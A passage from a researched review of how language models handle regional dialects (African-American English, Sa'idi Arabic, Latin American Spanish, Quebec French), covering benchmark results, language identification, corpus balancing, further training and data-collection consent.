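Yang then tested whether the tokeniser caused the gap by forcing nine models to read every text one character at a time. The gap in accuracy on the problems widened in five models and narrowed in four, so the way the tokeniser splits words when a model is in use doesn't explain it. The tokeniser could still have contributed during training, since all nine models learned from text it had already split and may have learned less about the words it broke up.

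Another experiment compared gradients, which describe how training on a text would change each of the model's parameters. The similarity of two gradients is 1 if the changes point in the same direction. Gradients for the dialect and standard English versions of a problem had an average similarity of 0.35, while those for two different problems in standard English had 0.57. Removing 15% of the characters from a standard English problem had about the same effect as changing the dialect (0.36). Yang concludes that dialect is harder for models to learn from. The result doesn't quite support that, because a text that a model predicts poorly should change it in a different direction from a text it predicts well. This difference may be how a model learns a dialect.

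Developers usually train a base model further using reward models, which are programs that score its answers. A reward model that consistently scores dialect lower would push the finished model away from it. Eight of the ten reward models that Yang tested scored one variety higher overall by a statistically significant margin, but which variety scored higher depended on the task. Standard English scored higher in problems about algorithms, and African-American English scored slightly higher in logic and planning, though all the differences were small. Single tokens that occur only in dialect, such as *wanna*, scored higher than tokens that occur only in standard English.

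The models also solved fewer problems in African-American English. Accuracy fell by 3.1 percentage points, compared with at most 1.2 for texts with random typing errors or translations into other languages. The gap appeared in every model family tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

Yang concludes that every step of building a model introduces some of the disadvantage. The measurements show a difference at every step, but a difference in reward scores, for example, doesn't show whether later training widened the gap. Yang trained no models and acknowledges that the experiments cannot identify when the disparities arise.

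### Cairo and the south of Egypt

The same approach works within a country. In *Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others*, Eida, Dolan and colleagues (2026) compared the prestigious Arabic of Cairo with Sa'idi Arabic, a southern Egyptian variety that is scarce online. They made 134 pairs by changing sentences from a Sa'idi corpus, usually replacing a single feature with its Cairene form. For each pair, they wrote a third version with a meaningless form in the same position. They then tested five models on all three versions and counted the version with the highest average probability per token as each model's preference.

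Four of the five models preferred the Cairene version about 80% of the time, the meaningless one about 2% of the time, and the Sa'idi one less than a fifth of the time. Llama 3.1, a general multilingual model, preferred Cairene about 50% of the time and the meaningless version 11% of the time. When the models ranked Cairene first, they ranked Sa'idi above the meaningless version around 90% of the time. So the models treated Sa'idi as real Arabic, but less likely than Cairene, even in sentences that were otherwise Sa'idi.

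NileChat is the most informative of the five models because its developers trained an existing model further on Egyptian text. It was the only one to prefer Egyptian Arabic to Modern Standard Arabic, so the extra training probably changed its preferences. But it preferred Cairene to Sa'idi about as strongly as the others did. It seems to have learned mainly the Arabic of Cairo from text labelled simply as Egyptian. Similarly, a model trained on more "African French" could still handle Senegalese French poorly.

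Eida and colleagues then tested whether this preference affects practical tasks. They inserted Cairene or Sa'idi features into multiple-choice exam questions and gave the questions to three models.

| | Change in accuracy, Sa'idi compared with Cairene |
|---|---|
| One feature changed | −1.7 to +0.1 points |
| Two or more features changed | −3.9 to −0.8 points |

The effect is small, and for some models and question sets it was not statistically significant. It looks much larger if only changes from Cairene to Sa'idi are counted. Of the questions that NileChat answered correctly in Cairene, it got up to 35% wrong when they contained a Sa'idi feature. But on the same question set, it also got wrong 32% of the questions it had answered correctly in Sa'idi when they were changed to Cairene. Most of these errors must therefore come from the model's sensitivity to small edits of any kind. The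 difference between the two percentages is a better measure of the effect of dialect.

### Regional words in Spanish

Vocabulary and grammar tests avoid some of the problems with perplexity, because a question about the word for a car has the same topic in every country, but their answer keys are a weak point.

*Es igual pero no es lo mismo* (Mayor-Rocher, Pozo et al., 2025), the test that includes *weón* and *bombilla*, gave nine models 30 multiple-choice questions, 20 on grammar and 10 on vocabulary. The models had to answer as a native speaker of each of seven varieties of Spanish. In one question, a Mexican should choose *córrele* ("run!") and speakers of the other six varieties should choose *corre*.

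| Variety | GPT-4o, correct out of 30 | Average score of nine models, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Peninsular (Spain) | 29 | 20.2 |
| Río de la Plata | 28 | 11.7 |
| Chilean | 24 | 11.7 |
| Continental Caribbean | 22 | 9.9 |
| Antillean | 21 | 8.7 |
| Mexican and Central American | 21 | 8.6 |
| Andean | 21 | 8.2 |

The average scores, calculated here from the published results, are lower than the share of correct answers because they include a penalty for wrong answers. Every model did best on Peninsular Spanish. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, also did well on Chilean Spanish, with only one mistake in the ten vocabulary questions. But 24 correct answers out of 30 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 63% to 90%, so Chilean's lead over the lowest-scoring varieties could be luck.

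A much larger test produced a different result for Chile. *Evaluating Geographic Lexical Knowledge in Large Language Models Across 21 Spanish-Speaking Countries* (Kawasaki, 2026) used VARILEX, a database in which local linguists marked the predominant words for 934 concepts in each country. For a car, VARILEX lists *auto*, *automóvil*, *carro*, *coche*, *concho* and *máquina*. Spain mainly uses *coche*, while Argentina uses three of the six.

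Ten models answered two kinds of question as if they came from a given country. One kind was yes or no ("Do you usually use *carro* for this?"). The other asked for every usual word from a list. The score for the list compares the model's selection B with the linguists' selection A by dividing the number of words in both by the number in either. Since a random selection would also get some words right, Kawasaki corrected for chance:

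J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

adjusted J = (J − E) / (1 − E), where E ≈ st / (N(s + t) − st)

The sizes of the two selections are s and t, and N is the number of words on the list. If the correct answer for Spain is *coche* and the model chooses *coche* and *carro*, J is 1/2. With s = 1, t = 2 and N = 6, E is 2/16, or 0.125, and the adjusted score is 0.375/0.875, or about 0.43.

The next table shows GPT-4o's results for six countries. It also shows how much text from each country is in CEREAL, the web corpus of Spanish varieties, and how far the country's vocabulary is from Spain's, where 0 means identical and 1 means no words in common.

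| Country | Tokens in CEREAL (billions) | Distance from Spain | Yes-or-no questions (F1) | Lists (adjusted J) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 48.8 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Argentina | 12.8 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| Mexico | 10.8 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.39 |
| Chile | 6.6 | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| Colombia | 4.9 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Equatorial Guinea | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.38 |

All ten models had their lowest list scores on Chile, between 0.125 and 0.152, although Chile has the fourth-largest amount of text. Choosing the first few words on each list scored 0.137 over all countries. Equatorial Guinea has less than 1/300 as much text as Chile but did far better, probably because its vocabulary is closer to Spain's. A model that used Spain's vocabulary would get many of Equatorial Guinea's words right.

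This could mean that Chilean web pages contain few of the everyday words on the list, perhaps because people mostly use them in speech. But GPT-4o beat Qwen2.5 7B, a much smaller model, by at least 0.096 in every other country and by only 0.027 in Chile. If Chilean words were just rare in training data, the stronger model should still have recognized more of them. A fault in the Chilean answer key would explain why no model did well, and Kawasaki allows that annotation faults may contribute to the differences between countries. It would also fit GPT-4o's good result on Chilean vocabulary in the smaller test, though that test had only ten questions and some of the right answers for Chile were the same as for Spain. Until Chilean readers have checked the key, the score is poor evidence that models have learned less about Chile than about Equatorial Guinea.

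Results also depend on the form of the question. On the yes-or-no questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered "yes" so rarely that it recognised only 1.5% of the words that people do use, and scored zero for 15 countries. But on the lists, it did better than four other models. For most models, a high score for a country on one kind of question did not reliably predict a high score on the other.

### Quebec French

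The French tests compare Quebec with France. They don't include Senegal, but they show how much the choice of questions affects the result.

Grammar questions produced almost no gap. *QFrBLiMP* (Beauchemin, Veilleux and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,761 pairs of sentences, one correct and one incorrect, from a usage guide published by the Quebec government. Twelve native speakers chose the better sentence in each pair. For 77 open models, the sentence with the lower perplexity counted as the model's choice. Many of the larger models scored between 85% and 90%, just below the human result. The main exceptions were questions that depended on word meaning and questions about prepositions with no noun after them. On the preposition questions, people chose the sentence the guide approves 84% of the time, while ten of the eleven models in the main comparison did so less than half the time.

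These scores are weak evidence of how well a model handles Quebec French as people use it. Most of the rules also apply in France, so a model could learn them from newspapers published there. The guide also teaches formal usage, and the team warns that its sentences may not resemble natural text.

Tests on idioms found a large gap between Quebec French and the French of France. In *Idiom Understanding as a Tool to Measure the Dialect Gap*, Beauchemin, Tremblay and colleagues (2025) reasoned that a model can guess much of a dialect's grammar from the standard language but cannot guess its idioms, such as *Attache ta tuque avec de la broche* (literally "fasten your woolly hat with wire"), a warning to brace yourself. They gave 111 models 4,633 expressions from Quebec and 4,938 from France, each with one true definition and nine false ones. Significantly more errors on the Quebec expressions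 were found in 73 models, while 10 did significantly better on them.

The choice of expressions may explain part of the difference. The Quebec list came mainly from a general dictionary of Quebec expressions, while the France list came mainly from a book of the French public's favourite expressions, which are presumably well known. A fairer test would match the expressions by how many local people recognise them.

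The newest of the three tests measures knowledge of regional words directly. Chaoui and Khoury wrote five pairs of sentences for each of 241 word pairs, such as *casse-tête* and *puzzle*, and asked eight models which sentence was more typical of Quebec. They asked every question twice, reversing the order of the sentences, and counted an answer as correct only if the model was right both times. Random guessing would score 25%.

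| Model | Right in both orders |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67% |
| Mistral NeMo, Qwen3 8B, Aya Expanse 8B | 7% to 12% |

The three open models in the last row did worse than guessing because they chose whichever sentence came first more than 80% of the time. If each pair had been shown in only one order, they would have seemed to know about half the answers. They did poorly even when they noticed the regional words. Qwen3 8B identified the two differing words in 87% of its answers, about as often as Gemini did, but chose the right sentence in only 49% of those answers.

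A model may fail this test even though it understands both words. One that passes may still use *casse-tête* only when someone asks for Quebec French. To learn which words a model uses by default, an auditor has to give it ordinary writing tasks and count how often each word appears.

### From a model gap to a corpus gap

The evidence that the corpus causes the gap is largely a set of associations between models' scores and the amount of text available online. Mayor-Rocher and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between a variety's average score and the number of words from its countries in CEREAL. But this correlation comes from only seven points, and Spain is far above the rest on both measures. One such point can produce a high correlation even if the other six have no clear pattern. Mexico and Central America together have nearly twice as much text as Chile in CEREAL, but the models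 scored lower on their variety than on Chilean.

Kawasaki considered two explanations together across 21 countries, the amount of text in CEREAL and the distance from Spain's vocabulary. The amount of text was generally the stronger predictor for the yes-or-no questions, and distance for the lists. The distances come from the same answer keys used to score the models, so a fault in Chile's key would distort both its distance and its scores. Because there are so few countries, Kawasaki warns against treating either association as a cause.

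Beauchemin and colleagues summarise research from 2023 by Anjali Kantharuban and colleagues on dialects of 13 languages. The gap between a dialect and its standard form varied with the size of the available datasets, how similar the two vocabularies were, and how rich the dialect's speakers were. These factors tend to go together, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of data.

A country's population helps explain the results of some tests but not others. *Location Not Found* (2026) tested which country's facts a model defaults to when several countries share a language. The logarithm of a country's population accounted for 41% of the variation in this bias, and population itself for only 14%. Dunn and colleagues compared their scores with the logarithm of population and found no clear relation. The two tests measure different things, since a model can default to Mexican facts in Spanish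 and still predict Mexican tweets badly.

All of these studies use a substitute for the training corpus, because the developers of the main models have not disclosed how much text they used from each country. Chaoui and Khoury could not find a figure for Quebec French for any of the 13 models they tested. CEREAL contains text that one team found on the web, before any developer's own language identifiers and filters removed more. If these discard most of the voseo from Chilean pages, a count from CEREAL would overstate the amount of Chilean Spanish in the training data.

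Few studies run the experiment that would settle the matter, which is to train one model on a public corpus such as FineWeb2 and a second on the same corpus with the Senegalese pages replaced by an equal amount of other French. If the first model had a lower loss on Senegalese test texts, the Senegalese pages would be the cause, because the entropy, names and topics of the test texts would be the same for both models. The researcher would have to repeat the training several times, since models trained on the same text also differ a little by chance. Small models would be enough for a first result, and the FineWeb2 team already trained small French models to choose between filters. Studies that train an existing model further on dialect text come close to this design if they test the model before and after.

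The experiment can also distinguish a shortage of text from a labelling problem. The auditor could train a third model on the corpus plus the Senegalese French that the identifier had mislabelled or the filters had removed. If that model did no better than the first, the lost pages were too few or too ordinary to matter, and the auditor would have to look for the cause in the crawl or in the model's later training.

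## Correcting the gap

A correction works only on the step that lost the text, so the auditor's findings should determine the choice.

### Giving the identifier a location

If an identifier mislabels text from one country, its developers can retrain it on text from there, as Jurgens and colleagues did for EquiLID. They can also give it a geographic prior, which is information about the languages that are likely in the place a text comes from. By Bayes' rule, the probability of language L for a text X is proportional to a product:

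P(L | X) ∝ P(X | L) × P(L)

P(X | L) measures how well the text fits the language. P(L) is the prior, the probability of the language before anyone looks at the text. Suppose a short comment with voseo fits a model of Galician five times as well as a model of Spanish. With equal priors, it gets the Galician label. If the comment is on a Chilean site where Spanish is 1,000 times as common as Galician, Spanish is 200 times as likely as Galician.

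A prior can also help correctly labelled text pass a confidence threshold. In the earlier invented example, unfamiliar spellings lowered the probability of French to 0.67, and the rest was split between Occitan and Catalan. If the text comes from Senegal and the prior divides the odds of Occitan and Catalan relative to French by ten, the probability of French rises to 0.95.

Dunn and Edwards-Brown built this idea into GeoLID by training a separate fastText model for each of 16 world regions. Together the models cover 916 languages. Each includes 31 international languages, among them French, Spanish and English, plus the languages local to its region, for a total of 44 in North Africa to 325 in Southeast Asia. They treat every language within a region as equally likely, because estimates of speaker numbers are unreliable for many countries. For comparison, they also trained a baseline on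 the same data with all 916 languages and no geography.

On held-out samples of about 50 characters, the regional models raised macro-averaged F1 by 1.7 points (Southeast Asia) to 10.4 points (North Africa). The table shows F1 for the baseline, then for the regional model.

| Region | All languages in the region | Local languages only | OpenLID's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Africa | 0.886 → 0.990 | 0.972 → 0.986 | 0.969 → 0.990 |
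| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.947 → 0.980 | 0.970 → 0.979 | 0.968 → 0.983 |
| South America without Brazil | 0.960 → 0.995 | 0.994 → 0.997 | 0.969 → 0.990 |
| Western Europe | 0.921 → 0.967 | 0.950 → 0.963 | 0.982 → 0.991 |

Much of the gain comes from the baseline's poor performance on international languages. Its F1 for English was 0.34 in Sub-Saharan Africa, where the regional model scored 0.87. Without the 31 international languages, the gain for North Africa falls from 10.4 points to 1.4. On the data that OpenLID's developers had checked, it is 2.1 points. A corpus builder who already uses a strong identifier should expect gains closer to these smaller figures.

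Dunn and Edwards-Brown then ran both systems on 189 million tweets, drawn equally from 157 countries. The systems gave the same label to 87% of the tweets, with agreement ranging from 74% in South Asia to 92% in Brazil. Nobody had labelled the tweets, so these figures don't measure accuracy. When the two systems disagree, at least one is wrong, and Dunn and Edwards-Brown argue that it is usually the baseline, since the regional models did better on labelled text. But that text came largely from sources such as the Bible and Wikipedia, which are unlike tweets.

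The method should help Chile more than Senegal. Galician and Catalan aren't among the 31 international languages, so a Chilean comment can't get either label unless the South American list includes them as local languages. In Senegal, the likely confusion is between French and Wolof, and both belong on the regional list. The baseline gave the same label to only 41% of the tweets that the regional models labelled Wolof. Without human readers to check the rest, nobody can tell whether they were Wolof that the baseline missed or French that the regional models mislabelled.

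A geographic prior also needs a location, and most web pages don't come with a reliable one. It can mislabel text written by migrants. For example, if Wolof is missing from the Western European list, a Wolof comment on a French site will get some other label. GeoLID still gives all French one label and all Spanish another, so a builder who wants to know how much of the French is Senegalese has to store the location alongside the label.

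### Identification as routing

Dent, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Should We Model the Probability of a Language?* that developers should treat language identification as routing, with labels used to send each text to the right next step, such as a translation system or a set of filters. On this view, whether texts reach the right destination at an acceptable cost matters more than a high average score over a fixed list of languages.

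Their main example is Louisiana Creole, a language with a few thousand speakers that the leading identifiers leave out. Google Translate labelled a sentence in it as Bambara, a West African language, and produced nonsense. Louisiana Creole is common in an online group devoted to it, so knowing that a sentence came from there would make the language easy to identify. Older identifiers such as CLD2 accepted hints about the expected language or the ending of the web address, which the newer fastText classifiers can't easily use.

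Dent and colleagues describe two ways to add geographic hints. A hard gate removes languages that are implausible in a given place, and a soft gate only lowers their probability. Both are easy to add to systems that model each language separately. Restricting a fastText classifier's output after training can make the classifier unstable, which is a reason to train regional models instead, as GeoLID does.

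They also want benchmarks to supply context, such as the source of each text, which most benchmarks hide because it would make the task too easy. They would score narrowing the list of plausible languages separately from choosing among those that remain. The paper has no experiments, and it deals with rare languages rather than dialects of French or Spanish.

FineWeb2 already applies separate settings to each language label. To help correct the gap in dialects, a builder could extend this to each pair of language and country, so that Senegalese French has its own confidence threshold and its own reference text for judging quality. Dunn's method of filtering within each place of origin works this way. The language identifier would need no new label, but the builder would need enough text from each country to set the thresholds.

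### Balancing a corpus by country

When a country has too little text relative to its speakers, a builder can change the proportions. Dunn and Adams (2020), in *Geographically-Balanced Gigaword Corpora for 50 Language Varieties*, did this with the Corpus of Global Language Use and called the result GeoWAC. For each language, every country has a target share:

D(c) = population of c × share of people online × the language's share of the country's web text

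target(c) = D(c) / Σ D(k), where the sum runs over all countries k

The published procedure removes 1,000 words at a time from whichever country is furthest above its target, until the corpus reaches its intended size, which is about 2 billion words for widely spoken languages such as French and Spanish. It doesn't cut any country below 1 million words.

| French from | Million words | Share | Spanish from | Million words | Share |
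|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 352 | 16.9% | Spain | 191 | 9.3% |
| Canada | 352 | 16.9% | Cuba | 190 | 9.3% |
| Belgium | 348 | 16.7% | Chile | 190 | 9.3% |
| Colombia | 95 | 4.6% | Mexico | 188 | 9.2% |
| Senegal | 24 | 1.2% | Liechtenstein | 42 | 2.1% |
| Gabon | 19 | 0.9% | Guatemala | 34 | 1.7% |

The original corpus has 26.2 billion words of French. If the selection kept nearly all of the Senegalese text, balancing raised Senegal's share from about 0.1% to 1.2% by discarding more than nine tenths of the French from everywhere else. It added no new text from Senegal.

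The published shares don't look proportional to population. Cuba has about 11 million people and Mexico about 130 million, yet they supply the same amount of Spanish. Chile's share is about twice its share of native Spanish speakers. The largest contributors seem to have been capped at an equal amount. A shortage of Mexican text doesn't explain the result, because Dunn and Adams released a separate Mexican corpus of 746 million words.

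Balancing also magnifies errors in the country labels. GeoWAC has four times as much French from Colombia as from Senegal, probably because companies everywhere use .co addresses. Liechtenstein, with about 40,000 people, supplies more Spanish than Guatemala. These pages were a tiny part of the original corpus but became a noticeable part once balancing reduced the text from France and Spain.

The targets also depend on the language identifier, because each language's share of a country's web text is calculated from the same corpus. If the identifier labels much of Senegal's French as Wolof, the target for Senegalese French falls too. A builder should therefore correct the identifier before balancing the corpus.

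Dunn and Adams compared GeoWAC with web corpora that had no geographic balancing. Word frequency rankings correlated at 0.75 for French and 0.80 for Spanish. They also trained word vectors on both and compared the ten nearest neighbours of each of 1,000 common words. On average, only about three of the ten matched. So the corpora differ, but the comparison doesn't show that the balanced corpus is better for Senegalese French. Differences in collection and cleaning could also explain some of the gap.

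Discarding text can also make a model worse. *MzansiText and MzansiLM* (2026) describes a small model for South African languages and a variant trained on a more balanced mixture, with less Afrikaans and English and more of nine Bantu languages. The balanced variant generally did worse on two tasks than the model trained on the natural mixture. On most of the other tasks, both models scored near chance. A model can probably transfer more between two varieties of French than between these separate languages.

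The alternative is to find more text from the region. Latam-GPT, a model coordinated by Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence, draws on material from more than 30 institutions, according to Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty*. The material includes court decisions from Buenos Aires, library records from Peru and school textbooks from Colombia. Euronews (2026) puts the collection at more than eight terabytes and the funding at $550,000. Such sources add regional facts and vocabulary, but court decisions are unlikely to contain much voseo. A country with plenty of web text can also have its own corpus, such as the 41 billion tokens of European Portuguese presented in *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026).

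### Selecting a variety from an existing corpus

De la Torre Veguillas and colleagues labelled a corpus instead of shrinking it. They used the classifier described earlier to score all 250.9 million Spanish documents in MADLAD-400. They had trained it on 912,000 documents each from domains in Spain and Latin America, with at most 200 from any website so that a few large sites could not dominate.

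To select Spain's Spanish, they accepted documents from Spanish domains and from generic-domain sites that had at least 20 documents and a high average score. Each document also needed a score of at least 0.9 and no voseo or Latin American vocabulary. None of the 72 qualifying documents they read was Latin American, but with a sample that small, the true share could still be about 4%.

A mirrored rule selected 61.9 million Latin American documents. The team extracted training sentences from a sample of these and capped each country domain's share at 15%. A cap is simpler than GeoWAC's targets because it needs no population figures. It limits the largest contributors but does not ensure that a small country appears at all.

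They then adapted a translation model that had one tag for all Spanish, training one version with a new tag for Spain and another with a new tag for Latin America. Each version learned from about 1.2 million human-written sentences in its variety, with machine translations of them into other languages as the input. Each run took less than a day on one graphics card. The table shows how often the models made the expected choice on short English sentences, before and after training.

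| Choice tested | Spain, before | Spain, after | Latin America, before | Latin America, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday vocabulary | 62% | 97% | 74% | 83% |
| Informal plural "you" | 10% | 70% | 72% | 80% |
| Formal address | 100% | 73% | 100% | 100% |
| Sentences without "you" | 100% | 70% | 100% | 100% |

The model for Spain learned the regional vocabulary but also to overuse *vosotros*. It sometimes used the informal form where a formal one was right, or addressed the reader when the English didn't. The tests are small, with 97 sentences for Spain and 89 for Latin America, and native speakers did not systematically review the translations.

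The training unintentionally changed the output for the original Spanish tag. Afterwards, the old and new tags produced identical translations for 84% to 87% of sentences, so a user who wanted the earlier mixed Spanish had to go back to the original model. For Asturian and Aragonese, the team avoided this by training the model on the same source sentence with each tag, paired with a different translation each time. All the adapted models also became slightly worse at other language pairs.

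This correction doesn't cover Chilean Spanish, which has no label of its own, and the Latin American rule excludes voseo by design. A Chilean project could reuse the method with .cl as the starting label, but it would have to keep the documents this team threw out.

### Keeping the country with the text

Developers can also put each text's country of origin at the top of the document. *MAPLE* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) tested this on English news by training pairs of models on the same 41.9 billion tokens. For one model in each pair, the training data also included every article's web address, country and continent before its text.

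They then asked questions whose answers depend on the country, such as which agency publishes the census, and posed each question for two countries. A model passed if its scores for the possible answers shifted in the right direction for both countries. Both models were given the country. At 3 billion parameters, the model trained with locations passed on 24.1% of the pairs and the other on 21.4%. At 1 billion, they passed on 7.8% and 6.0%.

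The gains are modest, but the method discards no text. The models trained with locations also predicted new articles from every continent better when given the location. Mukherjee and colleagues tested the models on facts rather than dialect. The same heading on French pages might teach a model to associate *essencerie* with Senegal, though errors in the country labels would weaken the association.

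### Training an existing model further

Many developers can't rebuild a corpus and have to start from a finished model. They often use continued pretraining, which trains the model further on next-token prediction, using text from the target variety. More text in the language as a whole isn't enough. Beauchemin and colleagues tested eight French-specialised models on Quebec idioms, and none was in the best-performing group. Most of the models' extra training text was from France or translated from English.

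Khan, Khoury and Kosseim (2026), in *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, trained nine models on 30 million tokens each of text from Quebec itself, then gave them the same Quebec idiom test. The weakest model, CroissantLLM, improved from 27.5% to 35.7% after training on formal text. The two strongest lost 1.4 and 2.2 points but still scored higher than every model that improved. The researchers trained only a small set of added parameters, so their results may understate what further training can do for strong models.

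The kind of text mattered more than the amount. Leaving out public-domain Quebec literature lowered CroissantLLM's score with the mixed corpus from 33.7% to 28.3%, while leaving out Quebec Wikipedia changed almost nothing. Doubling the training text added 0.1 points. Informal text alone lowered the scores of eight of the nine models.

This result seems to contradict the idea that informal writing contains the most dialect, but the choice of test idioms may explain it. They come mainly from a dictionary, and old novels are likely to contain them. Two thirds of the informal training text also came from a single web forum. The forum text might have done better on a test of current slang.

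Further training can damage other abilities. CroissantLLM's score on a 178-question test of French reading comprehension fell from 56.2% to 37.7% after training on the formal text. Mixing in standard French recovered about half of the loss seen with the mixed corpus and left the idiom score unchanged. The average over four French tests barely changed, because sentiment analysis got worse as reading improved. An auditor should therefore look at each test separately.

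### Understanding a dialect and writing it

A model can understand a dialect without ever writing it. Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026) studied this in *DiaLLM*, using three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They trained the models further on about 20 million tokens of speech and writing from the International Corpus of English, covering 18 varieties from countries such as India, Nigeria and Jamaica.

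Painter and colleagues next tried fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example questions and answers. One version used answers in ordinary English, and the other used answers that a program had rewritten with grammatical features of Australian, Indian or Northern British English. Finally, they tried three methods of preference training, which teaches a model to favour some answers over others.

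After continued pretraining on dialect text, the models' answers contained almost no dialect features. These appeared only after fine-tuning on the rewritten answers. Preference training then changed how the models wrote but hardly affected their benchmark scores, so the change would not have been visible from the benchmarks alone.

For each variety, two people familiar with it compared answers from the ordinary and dialect-trained versions of one of the models, Llama 3.1, without knowing which version had written which answer. Excluding ties, they judged the dialect-trained version more dialectal in 84% of comparisons for Indian English and 87% for Northern British English. For Australian English the figure was 48%, no better than chance.

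Rewarding dialect features directly did not work well. Two of the preference methods used a program that scored answers by how many listed features they seemed to contain. The method that raised this score the most produced the answers that judges found least dialectal.

The judges compared how dialectal the answers were, not whether a local person would write them. One Northern British answer referred to advice that would "align with me core values", an unlikely mixture of dialect grammar and business English. Painter and colleagues warn that the rewriting rules may introduce stereotyped patterns. A model that learned to add *weón* to every sentence would score well on a count of Chilean words but would irritate most Chileans. Answers written by Chileans would be a better source, though slower to collect.

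### Adding non-standard text from the start

Azurmendi, Fernandez de Landa and colleagues (2025), in *BERnaT*, came closer to a controlled test of the corpus by training Basque models from scratch. They trained one set of models on 1.22 billion words of mostly standard Basque, another on non-standard text, and a third on both. The non-standard text was 188 million words of social media posts and 21 million words of older books, many of them in regional dialects. The models classify text and don't generate it. The table gives the average scores of the largest models, which have 355 million parameters.

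| Test | Standard text only | Non-standard text only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine tasks in standard Basque | 76.8 | 74.5 | 77.9 |
| Six tasks in non-standard Basque | 73.1 | 71.9 | 73.8 |
| Reasoning about sentences, Western dialect | 72.5 | 58.8 | 72.1 |
| Reasoning about sentences, Navarrese dialect | 69.8 | 61.9 | 66.7 |

The results only partly support Azurmendi and colleagues' conclusion that the combined corpus consistently gives better models. On standard Basque, the whole gain came from one task, finding words that refer to the same thing, where the score rose from 58.0 to 69.7. On the other eight tasks together, the combined model was slightly worse. On non-standard Basque, it was better in five of six tasks, by 1.6 points at most. The smaller models gained nothing on average.

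The model trained only on standard text did slightly better on the tests for all three dialects. All the models had learned this task from 392,000 translated examples in standard Basque, which may have outweighed any effect of the earlier training. The experiment suggests that a builder can keep informal and dialect text without much harm to standard tasks, which is evidence against strict filtering. The benefit for dialects remains unproven.

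### Repeated text and consent

A corpus builder can repeat text from countries with little text instead of discarding it from countries with a lot. To make Senegal 5% of a 2-billion-word French corpus, GeoWAC's 24 million Senegalese words would have to appear about four times each. Repetition adds weight but no new words or writers, and a model may start to memorise the repeated pages. Azurmendi and colleagues used their social media posts twice, once in chronological order and once grouped by author. Khan and colleagues used each scarce source only once and filled the gap with other text of the same kind.

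Grouping posts by author raises a question of consent as well. The Basque posts come from about 13,000 people, and one copy of the data combines each person's posts into a single document. Azurmendi and colleagues' description of the collection doesn't mention asking these people for permission. The informal Quebec text used by Khan and colleagues also includes Facebook, Reddit and YouTube comments. People in small communities are at greater risk, because a rare dialect and a few local details may be enough to identify them.

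A corpus built only with permission will tend to lack the informal writing in which dialect is most common, because formal publishers are easier to ask than thousands of people who comment on a website. The newspaper *Le Soleil* gave Khan and colleagues access to its articles, and the institutions behind Latam-GPT's text could agree to share it. Requests can also go unanswered. Painter and colleagues wanted to include more than 18 varieties of English, but some of the teams that held the data never replied.

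A project for Senegal or Chile could invite people to contribute their own messages, which would be slow but would supply reliable locations. If it collects public posts, it can at least remove account names, honour deletion requests and avoid publishing users' complete histories. Geographic priors raise a smaller privacy problem, since they work better the more a system knows about where a writer is. Dent and colleagues accept that some communities may not want such a system.

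### What a corpus maker should publish

Most of these corrections are hard to choose well without knowing where the text was lost, and only the corpus maker sees every stage of the process. The maker could publish a count for each language and country at each stage.

| Stage | Figures for each language and country | Problem they would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Crawl | Pages and words collected in any language | Little text online, or text the crawler missed |
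| Language identification | Pages under each label, including labels for noise | Mislabelling |
| Confidence threshold | Correctly and incorrectly labelled pages dropped, from a checked sample | Loss of unusual but correctly labelled text |
| Deduplication | Pages removed, and the country of the copy kept | Local versions replaced by foreign ones |
| Quality filters | Pages removed by each filter in turn | Filters that favour one country's writing |
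| Training mixture | Tokens the model reads, counting repeats | Text that survives but has little weight |

For Senegal, the identification row would let readers estimate recall from .sn pages as described earlier, without the gaps in FineWeb2's released version. The record should also state how the maker assigned countries, how many pages have no country, and how the totals divide between formal and informal pages.

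Parts of such a record already exist. GeoWAC reports the number of words from each country, which revealed the odd figures for Colombia and Liechtenstein. De la Torre Veguillas and colleagues released an index of all 250.9 million documents that gives each document's domain type and variety score and shows whether their rules selected it. They also stated that their Latin American selection leaves out voseo, so a Chilean developer knows not to rely on it. Corpus makers should disclose every deliberate exclusion in this way, along with the languages their identifier cannot output.

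The record would take little work to produce for a corpus such as FineWeb2, whose makers already keep web addresses and process the text in separate stages. They have to make the counts while the pipeline runs, because nobody can later recover pages it discarded without saving. For very small groups, the makers can round the figures or combine neighbouring places so the counts don't identify individual writers.
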